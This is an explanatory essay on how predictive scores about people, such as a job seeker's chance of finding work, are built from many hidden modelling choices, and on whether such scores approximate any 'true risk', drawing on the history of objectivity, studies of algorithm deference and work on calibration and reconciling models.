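# Why algorithmic predictions about people look objective, and the choices they hide

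## What is a predictive score about a person, and how is it made?

A predictive system is software that uses records of past people to estimate something unknown about a new person, so that someone can make a decision about that person. Its output is a score, which may be a number or a category. In an invented example, a 52-year-old nurse registers with a public employment agency after five years at home caring for her father. Her adviser types in her details, and the screen shows a 41% chance of finding a job within six months. VDAB's *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Flemish public employment service, describes a real AI model that estimates every day how likely job seekers are to be in work within six months. The service had 219,218 unemployed people from Flanders registered at the end of August.

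Employment agencies mostly want such scores to help ration advisers' time and training places, which are scarce. Other public bodies have the same problem. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes statistical models that help decide which child-protection cases need an investigation in person (Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a well-known one) and which homes an inspector should check for health hazards. The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026) reports that 63% of Europe's public employment services say they use AI to profile job seekers or match them with vacancies. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025, and 27% reported that AI was used in recruiting. Both figures probably overstate how widely scores are used, because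 matching software need not estimate anybody's prospects and a recruiting department may use AI only to schedule interviews.

### Where the 41% comes from

Before the adviser could see a score, somebody had to decide what to predict, how to describe a person as data, whose records to learn from, which errors to count and how heavily, what settings to try, which model to release, and where to put the cut-off. Agencies seldom document all these decisions for outsiders, but researchers sometimes do. For example, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) built a score for German job seekers from administrative records, much as an agency might, and reported their decisions in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*.

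The target is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, often a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. In Flanders, a footnote in the VDAB bulletin defines finding a job as at least 28 days of work within six months, including temporary and part-time jobs. By that definition, four weeks of agency shifts would make the nurse a success. Bach and colleagues predicted long-term unemployment, which German law defines as more than a year without a job, and they point out that a spell can end in their records simply because a person stopped dealing with the agency. In hiring, the stand-in can be even further from the aim. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, asks whether a "good" employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. The nurse's agency could have predicted how many months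 she would be out of work, instead of whether she would find a job within six months. Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022) predicted the length of unemployment from German records in *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*.

The software receives only a row of features about the nurse. A feature is one recorded attribute used as input, such as her age (52), her occupation (nursing) or her days in paid work over the past four years (zero). There is no feature for her father. The abstraction is the builders' choice of which attributes to record, in what categories, and which to leave out. The German records held more than 34 entries per person on average, since each new job, benefit claim or training course adds one. Bach and colleagues condensed them into 157 features for each spell of unemployment, including the number of earlier spells, the total time in work and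 the daily wage in the last job. This also took judgement. For example, where entries disagreed about someone's education, the researchers used the highest level on file. The nurse's agency could have recorded behaviour as well as history. In Belgium, Kern and colleagues note, the data include clicks on vacancies on the employment service's website.

The builders then need records of past people whose outcomes are already known. The people, places and years in the records the model learns from are called the training population. For the nurse, suppose it is everyone who registered in her region between 2021 and 2023. Nobody who registered last month can be included, because their six months are not up. Bach and colleagues started their data in 2010, after reforms had changed how Germany supports the unemployed. They left out spells of unemployment that began after 2016, because their records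 ended in 2017 and they needed a full year to see how each spell turned out. The records also did not cover the self-employed or civil servants.

Smaller filters matter too. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict households' economic behaviour, includes the task of forecasting whether an unemployed American will be in work a month later. It excludes any record that lacks the occupation or industry of the person's most recent job. The nurse's agency could instead have trained its model on the latest year alone. Bach and colleagues built a second set of models that way, reasoning that old patterns may no longer hold.

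Learning from these records means making errors small, so someone has to say what an error costs. That measure is the loss, and training tries to make it small on average. Squared error is a common choice. If the nurse finds a job, a score of 0.41 costs (1 − 0.41)², or about 0.35. If she does not, it costs 0.41², or about 0.17. Now imagine 100 past job seekers with exactly her features, 41 of whom found work. A model that sees only features must give all of them the same score *p*, and its average loss is

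$$0.41\,(1-p)^2 + 0.59\,p^2,$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0.41. In this simple case the percentage is the number that would have cost least on past people who look like her in the data. With 157 features hardly anyone has an exact double, so a real model also draws on people who are merely similar, and the builders' choice of model and features determines what "similar" means. They also choose how to add the errors up. Kaiser and colleagues ask how a fair system should weight the losses of different individuals, and the agency could have minimised the loss for whichever group the model served worst instead of the average over everybody.

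The computer does the fitting automatically. In logistic regression, the oldest and simplest of the usual methods, it finds a weight for each feature, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of −0.36 becomes 41%. Random forests and gradient boosting, two newer methods, combine many decision trees, each a sequence of questions about the features. Builders also tune the model by trying alternatives, such as different numbers of trees, tree depths and penalties for large weights.

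To tune each method, Bach and colleagues fitted it on data from 2010 and checked it on 2011, then fitted it on 2010 and 2011 and checked it on 2012, and so on up to 2015. They kept the setting with the best average ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a random person who became long-term unemployed has a higher score than a random person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They could instead have kept the setting that made the fewest mistakes among the highest scores, which are the ones an agency would act on.

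This process produces several finished models, and an agency normally releases one. Bach and colleagues produced eight, using four methods and two sets of training years. Suppose the nurse's agency released the gradient-boosting model because it had the best average on past data. It could instead have released the logistic regression, whose weights an adviser can at least read.

Once the nurse has a score, what happens to her depends on a threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into a category or an action. Kaiser and colleagues call this step the decision task, as distinct from the prediction task that produces the score. Budgets usually influence where the threshold is set. The German study tested flagging the riskiest 10% of spells and the riskiest 25%, to represent agencies with different capacities. If the invented agency can coach a quarter of its job seekers, and the lowest-scoring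 quarter all fall under 38%, the nurse misses out on coaching by three points. VDAB sets its thresholds at 35% and 50%, which would put her in the middle group, although its advisers' judgement also affects the grouping.

Another possibility is the "reject option" that Kaiser and colleagues propose, in which the system classifies people only when the score is below some value δ or above 1 − δ, and a caseworker handles the doubtful cases in between. With δ at 30%, a caseworker would handle the nurse's case.

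### What a test of accuracy shows

A model with enough freedom can memorise the records it learns from, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how well it will predict for anyone else. Builders therefore train the model on some records, the training data, and keep others apart as test data, whose outcomes stay hidden until the model has produced its scores. Bach and colleagues trained on spells that began between 2010 and 2015 and tested on all 89,710 spells from 2016. Testing on a later year is stricter than testing on a random slice of the same years, because an agency always scores people who come after its data. A good result means that the model predicts better than guesswork, on average, for people who were not in the training data, at least when they resemble those in the test.

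Accuracy is the share of people for whom the yes-or-no forecast matched what happened. It can make a poor system look good. Of the 2016 unemployment spells, Kern and colleagues count 11,508 that lasted more than a year, or 12.8%. A program that predicted "no long-term unemployment" for everyone would have been about 87% accurate and useless. When the best of the German models flagged the riskiest 10%, it caught 29% of the true long-term cases, and 37.2% of the people it flagged were long-term cases. Those figures imply an accuracy of roughly 85%, lower than the useless program's. Reported accuracies for systems in other countries range from 60% to 86%, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome was.

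Calibration is the more natural check for a percentage like the nurse's. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the predicted outcome. An agency can check this for a group but not for the nurse alone, because whether or not she finds a job in March, that one result can't show whether 41% was correct.

The test also doesn't check most of the builders' decisions. It uses the same target as the training, so a model that predicts 28 days of temporary work well will pass, whether or not that is the outcome the agency should care about. It has the same features, so the nurse's father is missing from the test data too. The usual summary measures don't evaluate the choice of threshold.

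A good test also doesn't show that the agency should have bought a better model. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare two ways to find a larger share of the worst-off people, improving the predictions and seeing more people. In their mathematical model, when predictions explain about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, as they estimate most current systems do, a small increase in capacity usually finds more of the worst-off than an equally small improvement in prediction. They found a similar pattern in the records of several hundred thousand German job seekers. The comparison leaves out costs, which an agency would have to add.

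### The claim against such scores

Critics of these systems argue that the adviser and the nurse see the score as a finding about the person but don't see the steps that produced it, so the choices made in those steps go without the justification they would otherwise need.

Its sharpest version comes from Höltgen and Williamson's *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (first posted in 2024 and published in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing). They trace the problem to the belief that each person has a true risk, which a good model approximates. On that view, a low average loss justifies a model however it was built. Without that belief, they argue, the target, the features and the other choices must each be justified separately. They do not object to making decisions about people from data about other people,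 which human judges also do. They object that the appearance of objectivity leads people to accept such decisions as justified too soon.

The second sentence of the criticism is the easiest to check, and it is often but not always true. Bach and colleagues found that detailed documentation of job-seeker scores is often unavailable to the public, and that outsiders can rarely learn which approaches an agency tried and dropped. Austria's employment service is an exception, since a detailed account of its model is public. VDAB publishes its definition of "work" in a footnote.

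## Why do such scores look objective?

If the nurse's adviser calls her 41% score objective, he could mean that it is true to the facts about her, or that nobody's personal judgement affected it. Or he could mean only that a fixed procedure produced it, so any colleague who typed in the same details would have got the same number.

These meanings often get mixed up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) separates the objectivity of a result, roughly its accuracy, from the objectivity of the process behind it. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), the historians Daston and Galison complain that people now apply the word to "everything from empirical reliability to procedural correctness to emotional detachment".

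The nurse's score comes from a fixed procedure. Once the agency has released its model, the model is a formula, so the score doesn't depend on whether the adviser likes her. But scoring people by the last digit of their registration number would also be a fixed procedure, and nobody would think the result was true. Unlike the digit, the nurse's score comes from a model that did well when tested on later records, though no such test can show that 41% is right for her.

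The score still depends on the builders' personal judgement, because they made their choices before the fixed procedure started. If they had released the logistic regression instead, she might have scored 36%, and every adviser could have reproduced that figure just as reliably.

Ordinary measurement also rests on choices, and it is still useful. A day in Durham that feels hot to a local and cold to a visitor from Mexico is 21°C for both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a problem that early thermometer makers faced. Mercury, air and water expand differently, so thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C disagreed in between, and nobody had a correct thermometer to check them against. Scientists eventually came to prefer air thermometers because they agreed best with one another. This made them reliable, but not necessarily the closest to the real temperature.

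The same article gives an example closer to government scores. The Nixon administration tied American social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would no longer depend on party politics. The index assumes that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, which is open to dispute. Economists used a lot of discretion in designing the index, even though officials use none when a payment goes up.

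"Objective" can mean that a procedure treats everyone the same way or that its results are accurate, and scores gain authority when people confuse the two. Suppose the nurse asks why she can't have coaching, and her adviser answers that the computer treats everyone the same way. He is right about the procedure, but she wanted to know whether her score was accurate. Institutions' claims can be misread in the same way, as when Austria's employment service promised the "highest objectivity possible" or when vendors advertise unbiased hiring. *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected costs and benefits of a project, passes for objective "and therefore unimpeachable". In practice it favours whatever is easy to count, such as how much a new overpass would speed up traffic.

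### How following rules became a virtue

Daston and Galison traced the ideal of the fixed procedure through scientific atlases, the illustrated books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learned what to look for. Until the early nineteenth century, atlas makers took pride in using their judgement. They chose the typical or ideal specimen from many imperfect ones and thought this made the picture truer to nature.

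Later in the century, their successors came to see the same judgement as a temptation. Under the watchword "Let nature speak for itself", they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, hoping for images free of human interference. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. Scientists admired machines partly for their limitations, since a camera has no theory and so can't alter a picture to fit one. But an atlas is meant to show what is characteristic of a thing, and the newer atlas makers risked giving that up because they so distrusted the judgement their predecessors had used to pursue truth.

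In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) draws on his book *Trust in Numbers* to argue that people insist on impersonal rules where they distrust one another. A weaker profession has to show that it followed the rules, while a secure elite can use its discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone could mislead, and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. According to Porter, they kept making judgements behind an appearance of routine calculation.

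His longest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise construction. Railways and electricity companies, which resented competition from public works, sent representatives to Congress to attack the figures. They made the Corps explain its sampling methods, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates.

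The Corps had worse trouble with the Bureau of Reclamation, an agency that built irrigation dams in the West. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to determine which of them got the project. But each agency had its own method of calculating benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. Both agencies had followed a procedure, but this did not ensure that their answers agreed or were true. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed uniform methods and increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

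Porter thinks the economists had influence because others assumed that they added nothing of their own, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". He does not think they became a new ruling class. An employment agency that rations coaching is in a similar position. An adviser who turns the nurse away on his own judgement has to defend it, but if he points to 41%, he seems to have made no decision.

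This history explains why agencies adopt numbers better than it explains whether anyone believes them. The railways plainly didn't believe the Corps. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, also suggests that calculation didn't replace judgement, since it describes the Corps as mixing the objective with the subjective to suit the customs of Congress. The history does offer a point in favour of rules, because the Corps had to spell out its methods once it had published numbers that opponents could attack. But those opponents were railways and power companies, which had far more resources than an unemployed nurse.

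### Letting the data speak

Enthusiasts for machine learning went further, claiming that with enough data nobody needs a theory. Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, wrote in 2008: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson explains that this idea is attractive because a program that learns from records has no feelings about the case and does not speculate. It therefore seems to deal in "just the facts", like the detective in the American police series *Dragnet*.

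Johnson objects that facts about past people never settle what to conclude about a new one. Suppose that in the agency's records nurses find work quickly, people with long gaps in employment find it slowly, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. The records then fit a rule that gives occupation more weight than the gap about as well as a rule that does the opposite. The two rules give most people similar scores, but they give a nurse with a long gap very different ones. The software still returns one number, because its builders chose a type of model and a penalty on large weights, and those choices favour one rule over the other.

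This argument shows that learning from data requires assumptions, but not that those assumptions are political or unfair. A defender of value-free science can reply that builders should consider only things like accuracy and simplicity. Johnson thinks this reply fails. It looks weakest when someone must decide which mistakes are worse, as in setting a threshold.

*The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) offers some of the best evidence of how these choices become hidden, drawn from 21 months of fieldwork among people who build machine-learning systems. Moss spent a year of that time as a technical writer at a research lab in Brooklyn. At one meeting, a senior researcher told the team that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the formula that guides training, such as the loss. The researcher meant this as practical advice. People choose the goal, and the more fully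 they describe it, the easier it is to automate the rest.

Moss also followed a trainee at a bootcamp, a short course that prepares people for data science jobs. The trainee was using a program called xgboost to build a system that would recommend products to online shoppers. The trainee had to transform the data to fit the program, research its settings, try many of them, write code to automate some of the trials, and check the results more than once. The slide for the prospective employer left out all of this work. It showed an icon for the data, an arrow to a blue box labelled "xgboost", and arrows from the box to the three products that a customer was most likely to buy.

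Some of the work is hidden even from the builders. Moss prints a program of about 45 lines that fits a straight line to data, then shows a popular software package doing the same job with one line. The package has default settings, which practitioners often leave alone even when changing them could considerably alter the result.

Nobody's benefits depended on the trainee's shopping recommendations, and we can't learn from this kind of fieldwork how common such slides are. But Bach and colleagues also had to clean records and try out settings for their German job seekers, and a score of 41% on an adviser's screen shows even less of that work than the slide did. Scores can also look objective when the people who build them doubt that they are. Researchers at the Brooklyn lab sometimes asked each other, "is this even science?"

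Builders can also decline responsibility for how their software is used. Green's *Data Science as Political Action* describes a 2018 conference where a computer scientist presented software for classifying crimes as gang-related. When the audience asked about bias and who would use the software, he replied, "I'm just an engineer." If a police officer who later uses such software says that the computer made the classification, neither the builder nor the officer takes responsibility for it.

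### Do people defer to scores?

The discussion so far explains how a score could gain more authority than it deserves. Surveys and experiments on whether people actually defer to scores have had mixed results.

Much of the public doubts that algorithms are objective. Johnson cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought that programs would always reflect it. In Pew's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 47% of Americans thought that AI would do better than people at treating all job applicants in the same way, and only 15% thought it would do worse. Many people therefore seem to accept that software applies a fixed procedure, yet 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision.

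People can rely more on a number when they think an algorithm produced it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them a suggested figure, and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same suggestion, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved about 45% of the way towards the suggestion if they thought an algorithm had made it, and about 30% if they thought people had. The effect was weaker among national-security staff who made forecasts for a living. They relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

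An earlier paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, seems to show the opposite. Participants could bet a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

The two results are compatible, because the people guessing weights had not watched the algorithm fail. An employment adviser seldom sees a clear mistake, since a woman with a 41% chance of finding work who then finds it hasn't proved the score wrong. That should make him trust the score more, though his professional experience should make him trust it less.

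The most direct evidence about officials comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Dutch officials may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because the authorities' use of a discriminatory one had recently caused a national scandal over childcare benefits. The experiments also don't show whether officials follow both kinds of advice too readily.

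People don't simply accept a computer's decisions about them as neutral. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) gave participants fictional cases in which a computer had turned someone down for a loan or a promotion, raised an insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight or frozen a bank account. Participants worried that the decisions were arbitrary, undignified and based on generalisations from other people. The style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles.

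These studies give only modest support to the idea that people see scores as especially objective. Lay people sometimes give an algorithm's advice extra weight, but the effect weakens with experience and can reverse once they see mistakes. The studies also measure reliance or a sense of justice, and someone can follow a number without believing that it is objective. The evidence that institutions and enthusiasts claim objectivity is firmer. Such claims continue, and *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) counts neutrality and objectivity among the common narratives about AI since ChatGPT.

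Such a claim can matter even where few people believe it. Moss points out that loan officers and parole board members may have to follow an automated system even when they would prefer not to. If the nurse's agency applies its threshold strictly, she gets no coaching, even if her adviser doubts the 41%.

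## Does a person have a true risk that a model can find?

Austria's employment service answered critics by saying that its scores follow "the real chances on the labour market" as far as possible. Höltgen and Williamson quote this remark as a typical mistake. The remark assumes that every job seeker has a true risk, in this case a true chance of finding work, that exists before anyone builds a model.

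An agency looking for the nurse's true chance might start by counting. Suppose 63% of people who registered in her region between 2021 and 2023 found a job within six months, compared with 44% of those over 50 and 71% of nurses over 50. All three figures are correct and she belongs to all three groups, so she seems to have three different chances.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, the group of people treated as similar when a frequency is used as one person's probability. He advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. This helps only a little in the nurse's case. Adding her four years without paid work might leave eleven past job seekers, five of whom found a job, and one more success would have moved the figure from 45% to 55%. Adding her town and the month she registered would leave only her. The agency also has to decide which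 way to narrow the group. If the records contain many nurses and many people returning from years of caring, but nobody who is both, the two groups may give very different figures. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in that case was to collect more data on people who belong to both groups.

Doctors face the same problem. Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that the number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and that other doctors might have used other categories. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, say that "truly individual risks do not exist", because a patient belongs to endlessly many subgroups and each choice of predictors picks out a different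 one. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, warns that if nothing favours one reference class over another, people can manipulate the statistics used in court, and the evidence loses the objectivity that made it attractive.

The philosopher Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every theory of probability meant to guide people's beliefs meets the reference class problem in some form, including theories that don't treat probabilities as frequencies. He would treat conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, John Smith has a chance of living to 61 only given some description of him, such as that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen doubts that even this settles the number, since two mortality tables can give different figures for consumptive Englishmen of 50.

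### From reference classes to machine learning

Höltgen and Williamson base their argument on the fact that a model predicts for a set of recorded attributes, not for a person. Two women with the same recorded attributes get the same score, even if one of them has a job offer that isn't in the data. So 41% is at best the true figure for the nurse's recorded attributes, not for the nurse herself.

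Höltgen and Williamson's next premise is that even the default rate among people with the same recorded attributes depends on which people and years are counted. They imagine a bank with millions of records, in which only three people have a particular combination of very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of the three defaulted. If the true probability of default for such people is two-thirds, the bank should turn away applicants with excellent profiles. But if the next two customers like them repay, the rate drops to 40%, and whether those two are counted may depend on whether the data covers ten years or twenty. People who build credit models want them to learn that people with high incomes generally default less, and so to give all three a low risk instead of two-thirds. Höltgen and Williamson also found that training on different years of American income data changed the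 predictions for many people.

Höltgen and Williamson conclude that there is no single value for a model to approximate. A defender of true risk can reply that it is the frequency that would emerge if the world produced such people without end, not the frequency among three people. Nobody can observe that frequency, and Höltgen and Williamson see no reason to believe it exists. They don't think physics provides a true risk either. Quantum mechanics is compatible with a deterministic world, and even if the world is fundamentally random, nobody could work out the quantum probability that a coin will land heads, let alone that a nurse will find a job. This seems to me a better argument that true risks would be useless than that they don't exist.

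The premise that links all this to hidden choices is about vindication. Suppose the nurse's row does have a true chance *q*, and a model gives it the score *p*. The expected squared error is then

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second part is the same for every model that uses these features, so the model with the lowest average error is also the one whose scores are closest, on average, to the true values. If *q* exists, a good test result would therefore justify a model however its builders had made it. Without *q*, the test still ranks models, but it shows only that one of them did better on average, by that loss, for that target and in that population. Somebody then has to defend the choice of loss, target and population directly.

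### Could software learn without a true distribution?

An obvious objection is that machine learning works. The standard theory explains this by assuming that all records, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed probability law, called the data-generating distribution. Patterns in old records therefore carry over to new people. If the law is a fiction, this success seems inexplicable. Nineteenth-century statisticians reasoned similarly. Adolphe Quetelet, struck by how regularly the same crimes recurred each year, explained the regularity with an invented "average man" who stood for the whole nation.

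Höltgen and Williamson answer with a theorem that requires only counting, not probabilities. It can be illustrated with an urn in which each ball is a job seeker, past or future, with a record of what happened to them. The builders draw some balls as training data and don't put them back. The remaining balls are the people the model will be used on later. A fixed rule, such as "anyone with a gap of four years won't find work", is wrong about some of the balls, and the builders want to know how often a draw like theirs would give a misleading idea of its error rate.

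There are 252 ways to draw five balls from an urn of ten. If a rule is wrong about four of the ten, 120 of these draws contain exactly two of the errors, so the rule does equally well on the drawn balls and on the rest. In only 12 are the four errors all in the draw or all in the rest. Draws from larger urns are much more reliable. With 1,000 balls, 400 errors and 500 balls drawn, more than 99% of the possible draws have an error rate between 35% and 45%.

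Learning complicates this, because the software picks its rule after seeing the drawn balls and may pick one that fits them by luck. The theorem therefore has to cover every rule the software could have picked. Let *l* be the number of balls drawn, and let at least as many remain. Let *h* be the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, which is the largest number of records that the available rules could sort into yes and no in every possible way. Take a tolerance ε, with *l* greater than 2/ε. The share of draws in which any rule's error rate on the remaining balls differs from its error rate on the drawn balls by more than ε is then less than

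$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}.$$

The fraction grows with *l*, and grows faster for more flexible software, but the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than the fraction grows. If *h* is 10 and the tolerance is ten percentage points, the limit falls to about 1% at 42,000 records. Bounds like this are usually very conservative, and builders often manage with far fewer records.

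As the urn grows without limit, the formula turns into the classic result of Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of learning theory. So the theorem shows that the theory doesn't need a data-generating distribution, though not that no such distribution exists. It also doesn't show that the agency's own draw is representative. The agency doesn't draw at random but takes everyone from 2021 to 2023 and leaves everyone who comes later. If hospitals stop hiring in 2026, its draw will turn out to be misleading. The conventional theory has the same problem when its fixed law changes, but the urn makes it easier to see the assumption that later job seekers resemble earlier ones. The theorem is also about error rates over many people, so it gives the nurse no guarantee about her own score.

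### What calibration offers instead

If scores don't approximate true risks, we need some other account of why they are useful. Höltgen's is that they predict how many events will happen. He calls scores calibrated for a set of people when

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i,$$

where *p* is each person's score and *y* is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. If the scores of 500 job seekers add up to 230 and 230 of them find work, the scores are calibrated for that set. The more familiar version applies the same equation to people with equal scores.

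An agency can use this to estimate how many people will still need help in spring and how much coaching to buy, without knowing which people they will be. Höltgen also shows how calibration can guide repeated decisions. Suppose you assign a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 3 to getting wet. Carrying it then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at every level, no other cut-off will give a lower actual total loss, even if the weather is completely determined in advance.

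Past calibration is also some evidence of future calibration. Suppose a method's scores are 20 points too high, on average, over a whole population. Höltgen calculates that fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 people would show an error below five points. Like the urn theorem, this evidence helps only if the agency's past job seekers are a fair sample of the people it wants to score.

Calibration is a weak requirement. An agency that gave every job seeker the overall rate of 63% would be calibrated overall, but its scores wouldn't help advisers tell one job seeker from another. A useful model must also distinguish between people, a property forecasters call sharpness. Two calibrated models can do this in different ways and give the nurse different scores.

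### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that individual probabilities are unknowable. They argue that two parties who agree on the data can't keep disagreeing about many people, because the disagreement shows where to look for a mistake. In an invented example of their method, 400 past job seekers fall into four equal groups. Model A looks only at their occupation, and Model B only at whether they have a long gap in employment.

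| Group (100 people each) | Found work | Model A | Model B | Model A after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, no long gap | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Nurses, long gap | 40% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Others, no long gap | 60% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Others, long gap | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Both models are calibrated. Of the 200 people Model A gave a 60% chance of finding work, 120 found it, and of the 200 people Model B gave a 30% chance, 60 did. But Model A gives a nurse with a long gap in employment a 60% chance, while Model B gives the same nurse 30%.

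The parties first decide how big a difference between the models matters to them, say 20 points. They then take the people whose two scores differ by more than that and split them by which model scores them higher. Model A is higher for nurses with a long gap, and Model B is higher for other workers without one. When two models give a group average scores more than 20 points apart, at least one must be off by more than 10 points, and the parties can use the records to check which. Here 40% of the nurses with long gaps found work. Model A is off by 20 points and Model B by 10, so the parties lower Model A's score for that group to 40%. They correct Model A's score for the other group in the same way, raising it to 60%. The models now never differ by more than 10 points, so the parties stop. Model A's average squared error has fallen from 0.24 to 0.22.

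Every correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, estimate how many rounds of correction and how many records it needs. Suppose the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the parties want 95% confidence that they will agree to within five points about 95% of people. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds, which a computer can do in seconds, and at most 34,000 records. An outcome as uncertain as the nurse's would start with a larger error. At 0.2, the same formulas give 1,600 rounds and about 48,000 records, still within reach of a national agency.

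Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem has no statistical solution when an agency makes a single prediction about a single person. But when an agency makes predictions about thousands of people, and two equally well-supported models differ greatly about many of them, it can always use each model to correct the other until they no longer differ so much. Ordinary training often produces such pairs of models. Roth and colleagues attribute this to builders searching only among models of one type, such as decision trees of limited depth, whereas a model corrected by another can be of any type.

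Roth and colleagues stress that the method guarantees agreement, not truth. In the table, Model A gives 60% to nurses without a gap, 80% of whom found work, and nobody notices the error because Model B gives them a similar figure, 70%. They also describe two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, and the chance of rain is 100% on those days and 0% on the rest. We could not tell from any record of past weather which world we live in. But if someone forecast the rain more accurately than our 50% model, we would have to admit that the model was wrong.

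*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) offers a standard for a good model that doesn't require anyone to know a true probability either. An auditor receives a file on past job seekers that contains either their real outcomes or outcomes a computer has invented. The computer invents them by tossing a coin for each person, weighted by the model's prediction, so that the nurse "finds work" 41% of the time. The model passes if no auditor from a chosen family can distinguish the two versions by more than a small margin of error.

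How hard it is for a model to pass an audit depends on what the auditors can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see only patients' files and outcomes, or also the program's predictions for those patients. It might also be able to query the program about other patients, or read its code. The test in which the board sees the predictions is closely related to multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many chosen groups. For boards that can query the program or read its code, they prove, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, that a passing model may have to be far more complex than the auditors' tests. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the programs that produce risk scores used in court, since looking at past predictions is a weaker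 check.

### What reconciliation leaves out

Höltgen and Williamson object that this work takes the abstraction as given. The parties must already agree on what the row of features contains and which outcome counts. If the records have no column for people who cared for a parent, reconciling cannot reveal that those people do better or worse than others with a gap. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) later applies the procedure to five public datasets about matters such as credit and crime, and notes as an advantage that it works on predictions rather than on the underlying data. For the nurse this is also a limitation, because the procedure cannot supply information missing from the records.

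Roth and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say that anything important missing from the row can be added, and that their method needs no more records even if each row gives the position of every molecule in a person's body. This is correct, but only because the method checks averages over large groups and changes every score in a group by the same amount. Even with complete data on the nurse's molecules, her score would still change only by the same amount as the rest of her group's.

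The other complaint is that the theory assumes fresh draws from one stable source, but an agency can't put a job seeker back and draw the same person again in the same labour market. I find this objection weaker than the one about the abstraction, at least for averages, because Höltgen and Williamson's own urn example suggests that a large finite population can often replace endless draws. The objection does count against the idea that more data will eventually reveal the chances of somebody with a unique profile, and against assuming that a model reconciled on 2023 records is still reconciled in 2026. Roth and colleagues state that they assume their sample represents the population of interest.

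Roulette is about the best case for the idea of a data-generating distribution, and Höltgen and Williamson accept the idea there as a useful idealisation. Casinos repeat the spin thousands of times, and sorting the spins by weekday or by croupier gives nearly the same frequencies. Even so, in the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the casino's odds, and used it in casinos. The usual 1 in 37 for a single number therefore depends on describing the spin without the motion of the ball and wheel.

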